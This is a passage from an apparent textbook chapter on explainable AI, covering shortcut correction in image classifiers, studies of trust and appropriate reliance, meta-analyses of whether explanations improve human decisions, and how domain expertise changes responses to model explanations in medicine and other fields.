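Schramowski and colleagues then tried the method on a real problem. They photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. A network that used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera, classified 99% of the discs correctly. This accuracy seemed too high, because some of the infected leaves had no visible symptoms.

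Heatmaps showed that the network recognised infected leaves largely by the gel. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty. The new heatmaps highlighted only the leaf, and often the diseased spots.

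They had no pictures without the misleading gel, so they replaced the background in the test pictures with a uniform average:

| Test pictures | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole pictures | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. The correction clearly made the network less dependent on the gel. It worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but that network still used the background to some extent at every penalty setting. The hyperspectral network could use the leaf instead, because much of the useful information about the leaf lies outside the visible range.

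In 2023 Friedrich and colleagues compared several methods of this kind in *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour*. All of them could correct a model, but how well each worked depended considerably on the task.

### A corrected explanation and an uncorrected model

The corrected network's heatmaps left out the background, but changing the background still lowered its performance by 8 to 13 percentage points. This may be simply because the artificial backgrounds were unusual. The network may also still have used the gel. The penalty applied to its last convolutional layer, where each unit receives input from a whole area of the picture. A unit on the leaf can therefore respond to the gel beside it, and the heatmap would show that response on the leaf.

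The penalty also misses any feature that affected the score but has a gradient of zero. Ana lost eight points for applying at 2 a.m., but applying a minute earlier or later would not have changed her score. So even if an analyst marks the time as irrelevant, the penalty for her application is zero and she still loses the eight points. A real network would have a steep slope at midnight rather than a sudden step, but the penalty affects the slope only if some training examples lie on it.

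The corrected model therefore needs a test that doesn't use the explanation it was trained to improve. One such test is to change the marked feature and rerun the model, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the backgrounds.

### Experts' mistakes and time

Experts can also mark the wrong things. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even specialists don't always know the right reasons, especially for leaves at an early stage of infection. The infection may have changed the gel, which would make the gel a real sign of disease in the laboratory, though useless in a field. As with the asthma term, whether the biologist's correction was right depends on where people will use the model.

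Ross and colleagues found some evidence that a mistaken correction can reduce a model's accuracy. They made small pictures that a network could classify by either of two valid rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule, but with little training data it was less accurate than with no marks. In practice there might be no second rule, and the network would lose its only good clue. They penalize the network for relying on marked features instead of deleting those features, partly because experts' marks can be imprecise.

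Switching rules took about 1,000 marked pictures, 5% of the total, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. The biologist had even less to do, because one decision covered every picture. A radiologist who had to outline the relevant area on each scan would need far longer. Schramowski and colleagues say that nobody knows how many rounds of correction a model needs. Beckh and colleagues found that mostly machine-learning scientists and developers, rather than subject experts, feed knowledge from explanations back into training.

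To save experts' time, Ross and colleagues also trained a series of networks without any expert marks. They treated the features the first network relied on most as irrelevant when training the second, and so on. An expert then only has to choose among a few trained networks, but must still recognise which one relies on the right features. For x-rays, a radiologist could do this better than a patient. On the digits with grey squares, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained without squares, but a later network went back to using the squares in some cases.

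## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Experts can use a model's explanations to correct it, but most people who see an explanation only decide whether to follow one prediction. A credit analyst, for example, might learn that the lender's network recommends refusing Ana because of her late payment, and then accept or override that recommendation. To test whether explanations improve these decisions, researchers give some people only the prediction and others the prediction with an explanation, then compare how often each group decides correctly.

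### Trust, reliance and understanding

Researchers also measure several things other than correct decisions:

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The belief that the model is competent and will help | Answers to a questionnaire |
| Reliance | Acting on the model's advice | How often people's final decisions match the advice, or how often they switch to it after first deciding otherwise |
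| Appropriate reliance | Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice | The same rates, calculated separately for right and wrong advice |
| Understanding | Knowing how the model behaves | Predicting its output on new cases, or rating one's own understanding |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. In many recent experiments, people make a decision, see the model's advice, and then decide again. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to the model's advice when it is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

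Trust is a poor substitute for any of these. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had about 300 people predict which university students would drop out, with advice that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. The correlation between people's reported trust and how often they agreed with the advice was only 0.25. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. Asking people to decide before seeing the advice made them accept wrong advice more often, so this procedure, which researchers use to measure switching, may change how much people rely on a model.

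Understanding a model doesn't guarantee good decisions either, because someone can predict its output perfectly without knowing whether that output is right.

### Ten cases with two wrong predictions

Suppose an analyst reviews ten applications, and the network is wrong about two of them. Each decision is to approve or refuse, so overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right answer. These are three possible results:

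| What the analyst sees | Right predictions followed (of 8) | Wrong predictions followed (of 2) | Agreement with the network | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 7 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Persuasive explanation | 8 | 2 | 100% | 80% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 8 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 80% to 100% without improving the decisions, because it corrects one decision but introduces an error in another. The explanation that exposes errors leaves agreement at 80%, so a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that it had no effect.

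Judging reliance by results makes the judgment depend partly on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two borrowers with identical applications. The model predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. The paper instead calls reliance appropriate when people follow whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the model, given what they know at the time. This definition is fairer to the person deciding but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate those probabilities.

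### Explanations compared with predictions alone

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between possible answers. The comparison of explained AI with no support covered 4,589 participants, and the comparison of explained AI with AI alone covered 7,706. The effects are standardised differences (Hedges' g), meaning the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals:

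| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained AI against AI alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Explained AI against AI alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 is about 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. The bird and email experiments with concept bottleneck models showed a similar pattern.

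Even the small added benefit is doubtful. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, which depends on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants afterwards. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations, and the differences between risk levels were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the four high-risk studies, out of 33, the estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The comparison with no support showed no such pattern.

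The estimated effects did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation either. They were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These averages cover very different tasks, so a small average effect doesn't rule out a large benefit in some tasks.

### The better of the two alone

A lender's analyst who is right 70% of the time might reach 77% with the help of a network that is right 80% of the time. That improves the analyst's decisions, but the lender would do better using the network alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore compared human-AI combinations with whichever performed better alone, the human or the AI. On average the combinations did worse (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than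 the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 studies behind this result. They suspected that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback*, which means showing participants the correct answer after each case. Only ten studies included such feedback.

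When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Feedback could plausibly help, because an analyst who learns which borrowers defaulted might notice that the network is usually wrong when its explanation emphasises a short credit history. But no study varied feedback experimentally, and the positive estimate rests on only 24 results. Studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the result stayed the same. Their conclusion that explanations help *only* when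 people can learn from feedback is still too strong.

Most of these studies predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI, with results up to October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This result is exploratory, and explanations could produce it by persuading people to follow the AI as easily as by helping them judge its advice well. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their average performance.

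### The cost of checking an answer

Fok proposes that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets people check the answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. On this view, explanations often fail because they don't make checking easy enough.

In the main example, a model predicts that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether the prediction is right. Without an explanation, they must either trust the model or search the maze. If the model draws a path, they can check whether it crosses a wall.

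Suppose solving a problem takes time $s$, checking an explained answer takes $c$, and the model is right with probability $a$. Someone who checks every answer and solves only the problems where the check fails spends on average

$$c + (1-a)\,s$$

This is less than $s$ whenever $c < a s$. If solving takes 10 minutes, checking takes 2 and the model is right 80% of the time, the average is 4 minutes. If the check never goes wrong, accuracy becomes

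$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

where $h$ is the person's accuracy on the problems the model gets wrong. Even a poor model can then help. In Fok's example, a model that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

Most explanations in published experiments don't allow such a check. A list of feature scores may show that Ana's late payment counted against her, but an analyst can't use it to establish whether she will repay. Whether an explanation allows a check depends more on the task than on the explanation's format. If a model highlights the sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace in a trusted source, a reader can confirm where he was born. But a reader who sees only the highlighted words that made a model call a film review positive can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may have changed their mind in the last paragraph.

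An unfaithful explanation could still pass this test. If the path through the maze is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model found it that way. Faithfulness matters much more to someone deciding whether to use the model on thousands of future cases.

Fok sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people check the AI's prediction. In all five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well with just the prediction and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were public.

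### Circuit boards, x-rays and used cars

A study by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, is one of the clearest successes. Workers at a Siemens factory looked at pictures of electronic products and decided which were defective. All of them saw the model's quality score and a picture of a faultless product. Some also saw a heatmap marking where the model had found a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in x-rays with the same two kinds of support:

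| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on cases without one.)

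The factory result fits the checking argument well. A worker can look at the marked spot, compare it with the faultless product and see whether a part is missing. The heatmap made workers better at both accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, and they still took about five seconds per picture.

The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the model's wrong predictions. Their improvement came from following the model more often when it was right. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a shadow, but the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which may be harder.

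In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied a task where checking is harder. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars cost more than $15,000. The model's advice was deliberately wrong half the time, and about half the participants also saw SHAP scores. Nobody received feedback. On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. Seeing the scores had a correlation of 0.04 with helpful switches and 0.11 with harmful ones, both too weak to distinguish from chance in a group this size.

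People who found the model more transparent made more switches of both kinds. Matschak and colleagues trace the harmful ones partly to greater trust in the model and partly to a feeling that the model was responsible for the result. They measured these attitudes with a questionnaire and didn't vary them, so the attitudes may not have caused the switches.

The scores gave participants no good way to check a price, as Fok would expect. But the two studies differ in many other ways. For example, the factory model was right about 96% of the time, and its users were doing their own jobs. A better test would change only how easy the answer is to check. Fok suggests asking people which of three maze exits has the shortest route. Drawing the shortest route to each exit should help, because people could compare the routes, but drawing only the route to the model's chosen exit shouldn't help much.

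### Reasons for and against an answer

Language models can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer, and users often can't check it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduced this situation with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basic science, but they could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

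There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
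| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column *false trust*. People shown arguments for and against did best on this measure and accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also did better than people shown the summary on every measure in the table, which matters because companies often show users a summary instead of the full reasoning. However, the two groups differed by about eight correct judgements out of 200, which could easily be chance.

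Palod and colleagues also conclude that the other explanations increase false trust. Their figures don't support this, since false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The argument in favour did make people accept more wrong answers than no explanation did (58.0% against 54.2%), but it also made them accept many more right answers.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it after the answer was given. They said this of the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

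Arguments on both sides didn't let participants verify an answer the way a path through a maze does. If the benefit is real, an explanation can help a little just by giving people a reason to doubt.

Doubting a model's answers is more useful when the model is often wrong, and here it was wrong half the time. Suppose people used a model that was right 90% of the time, and accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here. They would judge about 66% of answers correctly with arguments for and against, 72% with the full reasoning, and 90% if they accepted every answer. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a better model more. But an explanation that works well with an unreliable model could make decisions worse with a reliable one.

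## How expertise changes the effect of an explanation

Domain experts, such as radiologists and credit analysts, can compare a model's answer with their own. The engineer who built the model is an expert in machine learning but usually can't make that comparison. The people who judged DeepSeek R1's exam answers were in a similar position, because they could rarely solve the problems themselves.

The two kinds of expert can check different things. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest x-ray, and a heatmap highlights the lower left lung. A radiologist can see whether that area shows signs of pneumonia, but not whether the network used it. An engineer can blank out the area and rerun the network, or randomise the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, but can't tell whether the area shows pneumonia. A heatmap that only traces outlines, as those produced by guided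 backpropagation did, might look sensible to the radiologist because lungs have clear outlines.

### Students, doctors and butterflies

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people who know the subject respond to different properties of an explanation from people who don't. One property was faithfulness. The other was *alignment*, meaning agreement with existing knowledge of the subject, which for an expert is much the same as plausibility. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks:

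| Task | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Learned the difference during the study | Got no lesson |
| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Learned the difference during the study | Learned the difference during the study |
| Pneumonia or collapsed lung on an x-ray | Got no lesson | Knew the difference from medical training |

The students were therefore the experts in the first task and the laypeople in the third. If experts behave alike in both tasks, the reason is unlikely to be specific to doctors or to people who study computing.

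Each task had four pictures. Participants classified each picture themselves, saw an explanation of a model's prediction, and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Han and colleagues told them that a different model had classified each picture and that every model was 97% accurate.

The models and explanations were invented. Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the picture or an irrelevant part, and came with a faithfulness score that was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The score treats the explanation as a surrogate $g$ for the model $f$ and counts how often they nearly agree on $n$ altered copies of the input:

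$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \mathbb{1}\{|f(k) - g(k)| < \varepsilon\}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. These are the average effects on people's recommendations in the two tasks that had both experts and laypeople:

| Effect on the recommendation | Butterfly sexes: laypeople (doctors) | Butterfly sexes: experts (students) | X-rays: laypeople (students) | X-rays: experts (doctors) |
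|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, if the explanation was faithful | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Alignment, if it was unfaithful | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| Faithfulness, if it was aligned | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness, if it was unaligned | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

(Asterisks mark results that remain significant after a correction for the study's 36 tests, which requires p below about 0.0014.)

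Experts' trust followed alignment in every comparison, even in the monarch and viceroy task, where both groups had learned the difference. Laypeople's trust tended to follow faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons was significant, and it wasn't one of the two on x-rays. When an x-ray explanation was aligned, a high faithfulness score also raised the doctors' recommendation by 0.82, more than it raised laypeople's in any comparison, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0026).

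#### When following alignment is a mistake

Han and colleagues call the experts' behaviour a cognitive bias and think the laypeople were right to focus on faithfulness. But an expert has good reason to care about alignment if the explanation is faithful. Suppose faithful heatmaps highlight the right area for 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones. Seeing the right area highlighted should then multiply the odds that the model is sound by 90/20, or 4.5. If the heatmap is unrelated to the model, the two percentages are equal and the odds should not change.

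So the effects of 1.50 and 1.81 in the first row of the table could reflect good judgement. The effects of 1.05 and 1.11 in the second row are harder to justify, because the scores for those explanations showed that they contained little information about the model. In all four expert groups, alignment mattered somewhat less when the explanation was unfaithful, which suggests that experts discounted such explanations, though not nearly enough. Han and colleagues didn't test this difference.

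The laypeople may have made a mistake of their own. The only significant result for them was that they preferred models with faithful explanations when the highlighting was in the wrong place, but such an explanation is evidence against the model. They couldn't have known the place was wrong, but a high score alone was no reason to recommend the model.

The samples were small, and the butterfly experts had learned only one or two distinguishing marks a few minutes earlier. The study also showed everyone a faithfulness score, which users of ordinary explanation software rarely get, and taught them how to read it. Without the score, the laypeople would have had almost nothing to judge by, and the experts only the highlighting.

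### Who benefits in clinical studies

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. AI advice improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped experts more in two and helped non-experts more in six. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, including the experiment with radiologists by Senoner and colleagues, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

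These counts give a study of 30 people the same weight as one of 1,000, and the studies define "expert" differently. An expert may be a specialist rather than a general practitioner in one study, and a senior doctor rather than a trainee in another. Still, the mixed results are consistent with the small average benefit that Haag found across all kinds of users.

Jackson and colleagues think that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice, and that whether accepting it helps depends on how good they are compared with the model. Suppose a doctor is right with probability $h$ about a yes-or-no diagnosis, a model is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the doctor is right is

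$$\frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m) + m(1-h)}$$

If a model is right 85% of the time, a specialist who is right 90% of the time will be right in 61% of their disagreements with it, while a trainee who is right 65% of the time will be right in only 25%. When they disagree with the model, the trainee should therefore usually accept its answer, and the specialist should usually keep their own. An explanation can help either of them only by showing which disagreements are exceptions to this.

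Experts tended to be warier of the AI. They trusted it less or found it less helpful in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. They agreed with it less often in four of 11 studies, while the other seven found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In another, only experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain. But three studies found that explanations lowered clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong.

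There is much less evidence about clinicians' knowledge of AI. In the few studies that Jackson and colleagues found, teaching clinicians about AI didn't change how much they trusted it, but showing them how well the system performed increased their trust. Knowing more about AI didn't affect performance in one study and worsened it in another.

### Dermatologists, neurosurgeons and sonographers

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each diagnosed 16 pictures while seeing a model's prediction, then diagnosed them again with an explanation added. The explanation named features that dermatologists use and marked them on the picture. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

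Each person saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so the average gain was slightly less than half a picture per person. The explanations always came second, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from seeing the pictures again. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Years of experience didn't predict who improved, although an earlier study by the same group had found larger gains among people who used dermoscopy (examining skin with a special magnifier) more often.

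Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Without explanations, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. More experienced dermatologists generally looked at fewer points. The higher averages for disagreement suggest that experts examine a case more closely when the model contradicts them, and therefore less closely when they and the model make the same mistake.

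Explanations gave neurosurgeons no clear benefit in one trial. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

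The review counts this trial among the 23 of 34 studies in which explanations improved decisions, apparently because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% overall. But almost all of that rise came before anyone saw a heatmap, so the count overstates what explanations add to a prediction.

Two other trials in the review were less encouraging. In one, a hospital put an accurate model with heatmaps into use in its emergency department, but the 45 participating physicians didn't change their diagnoses. In the other, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and led to worse diagnoses.

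#### Ten clinicians and one model

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) looked at differences between clinicians. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that matched parts of the image to parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop could easily be chance (p = 0.6).

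With explanations, six people improved and four got worse. One person's error fell by 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6 days. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict the change. People who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved more, but a hospital couldn't use those later opinions to decide in advance who should see explanations.

Some comments suggest why reactions differed. One sonographer, whose error rose by 4.4 days, said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another was confused because the heatmap highlighted a part of the skull that people can't analyse by eye, but added that perhaps the algorithm could. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it, so they were experts in ultrasound but not in this way of estimating age.

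The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates than they did with both its estimates and explanations. If a model is more accurate than its users, an expert who rejects its answer because the reasons look strange will often be rejecting a better answer. Jackson and colleagues mention a similar result with a chatbot that reasoned about diagnoses better than physicians did but didn't improve their performance when they were given access to it.

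### Explanations that don't match the prediction

In most experiments, researchers vary whether the model is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, also varied whether the explanation fitted the prediction. A short test on identifying birds divided their 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with a model's answer and explanation. The model was wrong about six of the birds.

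Some participants saw a written description of the bird, and others saw the three most similar pictures from the training data. Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the model predicted, so a wrong prediction could have a correct explanation, such as three pictures of the wrong species. A correct explanation wasn't necessarily faithful, because nobody tested whether the model relied on the description or the pictures.

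These are the percentages of birds that people identified correctly:

| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, written descriptions | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, similar pictures | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, written descriptions | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, similar pictures | 8% | 43% |

The non-experts gained far more, but only the experts did better than the model's 50%. Experts were also more likely to keep a right answer when the model gave a wrong one. The evidence for that comparison is thin because non-experts rarely had a right answer to keep. At their rate of success, there would have been only about 20 such cases in the whole study.

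Some experts identified a bird correctly and then saw a wrong prediction with three similar pictures. They kept their right answer 57% of the time when the pictures didn't fit the prediction, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the predicted species (p < 0.01). Written descriptions made no significant difference.

Part of this gap arose because the pictures showed the bird's true species in about 60% of the cases where both the prediction and the explanation were wrong. An expert who had thought "Tennessee warbler" and then saw three Tennessee warblers had good reason to keep that answer, whatever the model called them. Pictures that explained the prediction badly could therefore still be good evidence about the bird. When the pictures all showed the wrong species, they gave the expert consistent evidence for the wrong answer.

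The similar pictures affected non-experts most when the model was right. In those cases, non-experts adopted its answer 26 percentage points more often when the pictures fitted than when they didn't (p = 0.01). A mismatched explanation can therefore lead people to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### What professionals say they want

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia and showed them alerts from a model that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will deteriorate. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert. For one patient, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, while the second method didn't list that sign.

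The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient either way. One senior doctor remarked that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Knowing the subject helps here because a nurse can take the patient's blood pressure instead of having to decide which explanation to believe, as the data scientists did in the study by Krishna and colleagues.

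But the clinicians didn't treat the two explanations as equally good. Twelve of the 14 indicated they trust a system more when it agrees with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred the second method in an example because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues showed only correct alerts, so we can't tell from the interviews how the clinicians would respond to a wrong alert with a convincing reason.

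The clinicians wanted short explanations that they could ignore when busy. They preferred trends in breathing or blood pressure to facts such as length of stay, which they already knew was a risk. Several wanted to know how certain the model was. They expected junior staff to need explanations more, partly for learning, and senior staff to consult explanations mainly when the model's output surprised them. They also expected to need explanations less once a system had proved reliable.

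The explanation a professional needs also depends on who makes the decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work. The six doctors made the final decision and wanted explanations that helped them verify the system's suggestions. The five bankers worked with systems that approved or refused loans, and they had to explain the results to customers. If Ana's refusal were a mistake, a banker in that position might have the expertise to recognise it but not the authority to correct it. Workers whose schedules or tasks came from a system wanted to be able to question its patterns over time.

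### A check on the model or a source of bias

One view of these results is that expertise protects people from a model's mistakes, because experts notice when a reason makes no sense. Another is that expertise makes people prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what they already believe. On both views, experts will reject an explanation that clashes with their knowledge. The views differ on what happens when the explanation fits that knowledge but the model is wrong.

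Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, provide some evidence against relying on medical expertise to catch a model's errors. Ten clinicians saw predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, each with three kinds of explanation. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, but the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Agreement rose with years of experience. It was lowest, at 70–80%, among the three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI, which hints that knowing about models may protect people from wrong predictions better than knowing about medicine does.

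The study's ten clinicians are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of other differences between them. The wrong predictions all came last, after five right ones that could have built up trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those cases were borderline, so agreeing with the model may sometimes have been reasonable. Bergomi and colleagues had no group without explanations and didn't record what the clinicians thought beforehand. The agreement might therefore have little to do with the explanations, and the study can't show whether the explanations confirmed the clinicians' opinions or changed them.

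The bird study did record first answers. Experts who saw three pictures of the wrong species gave up a correct belief because they were persuaded by evidence they knew how to read, which isn't confirmation bias. The x-ray experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to confirmation bias, since doctors credited models for highlighting the right part of the lung even when the score indicated that the highlighting was unfaithful.

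On this evidence, experts catch a model's errors mostly through their own judgement of the case. An explanation helps when it exposes something they can recognise as wrong, such as a heatmap that highlights the background or pictures of the wrong bird. It can also make them more likely to accept a wrong prediction if the reasons it gives look right. More subject expertise won't necessarily solve that problem, because an unfaithful explanation can look right even to a highly skilled radiologist.

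The evidence for asking experts to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's answer is poor. Spillner and colleagues found that people who decided first accepted more wrong advice, and a clinical study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that performance was better when the advice came first. It is safer for a hospital to divide the work between engineers and radiologists. Engineers can test whether the heatmaps are faithful before anyone uses them on patients, for instance by changing the highlighted areas and rerunning the model. Radiologists can then judge whether relying on those areas makes medical sense, and the hospital can compare their accuracy with and without the heatmaps on cases with known diagnoses.

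## What lay users and people subject to a decision need

Engineers can test a heatmap and radiologists can judge it, but the patient usually can't do either. A *lay user* acts on a model's output without training in the subject, for example by asking an app whether a sentence in their scan report is bad news. A person *subject to a decision*, such as Ana, has no output to act on. The lender or its computer acts on it, and she lives with the result. The two positions call for different explanations, because people in them want different things:

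| Aim | Explanation that can help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to act on the output | Evidence about the case that the reader can check, and how often the model is wrong | Whether the model used that evidence |
| Understand the reasons | A short, faithful account of which facts counted and in which direction | Whether they are good reasons |
| Contest the decision | The data and criteria behind it, and a way to reach someone who can change it | Whether the reviewer will listen |
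| Change the outcome next time | A counterfactual explanation limited to things the person can change | Whether the model will still be in use |

An explanation that serves one aim may be useless for another. If the lender tells Ana only that a smaller debt would have got her the loan, she can plan a new application, but she won't learn that her file wrongly includes someone else's late payment.

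### Reading a radiology report

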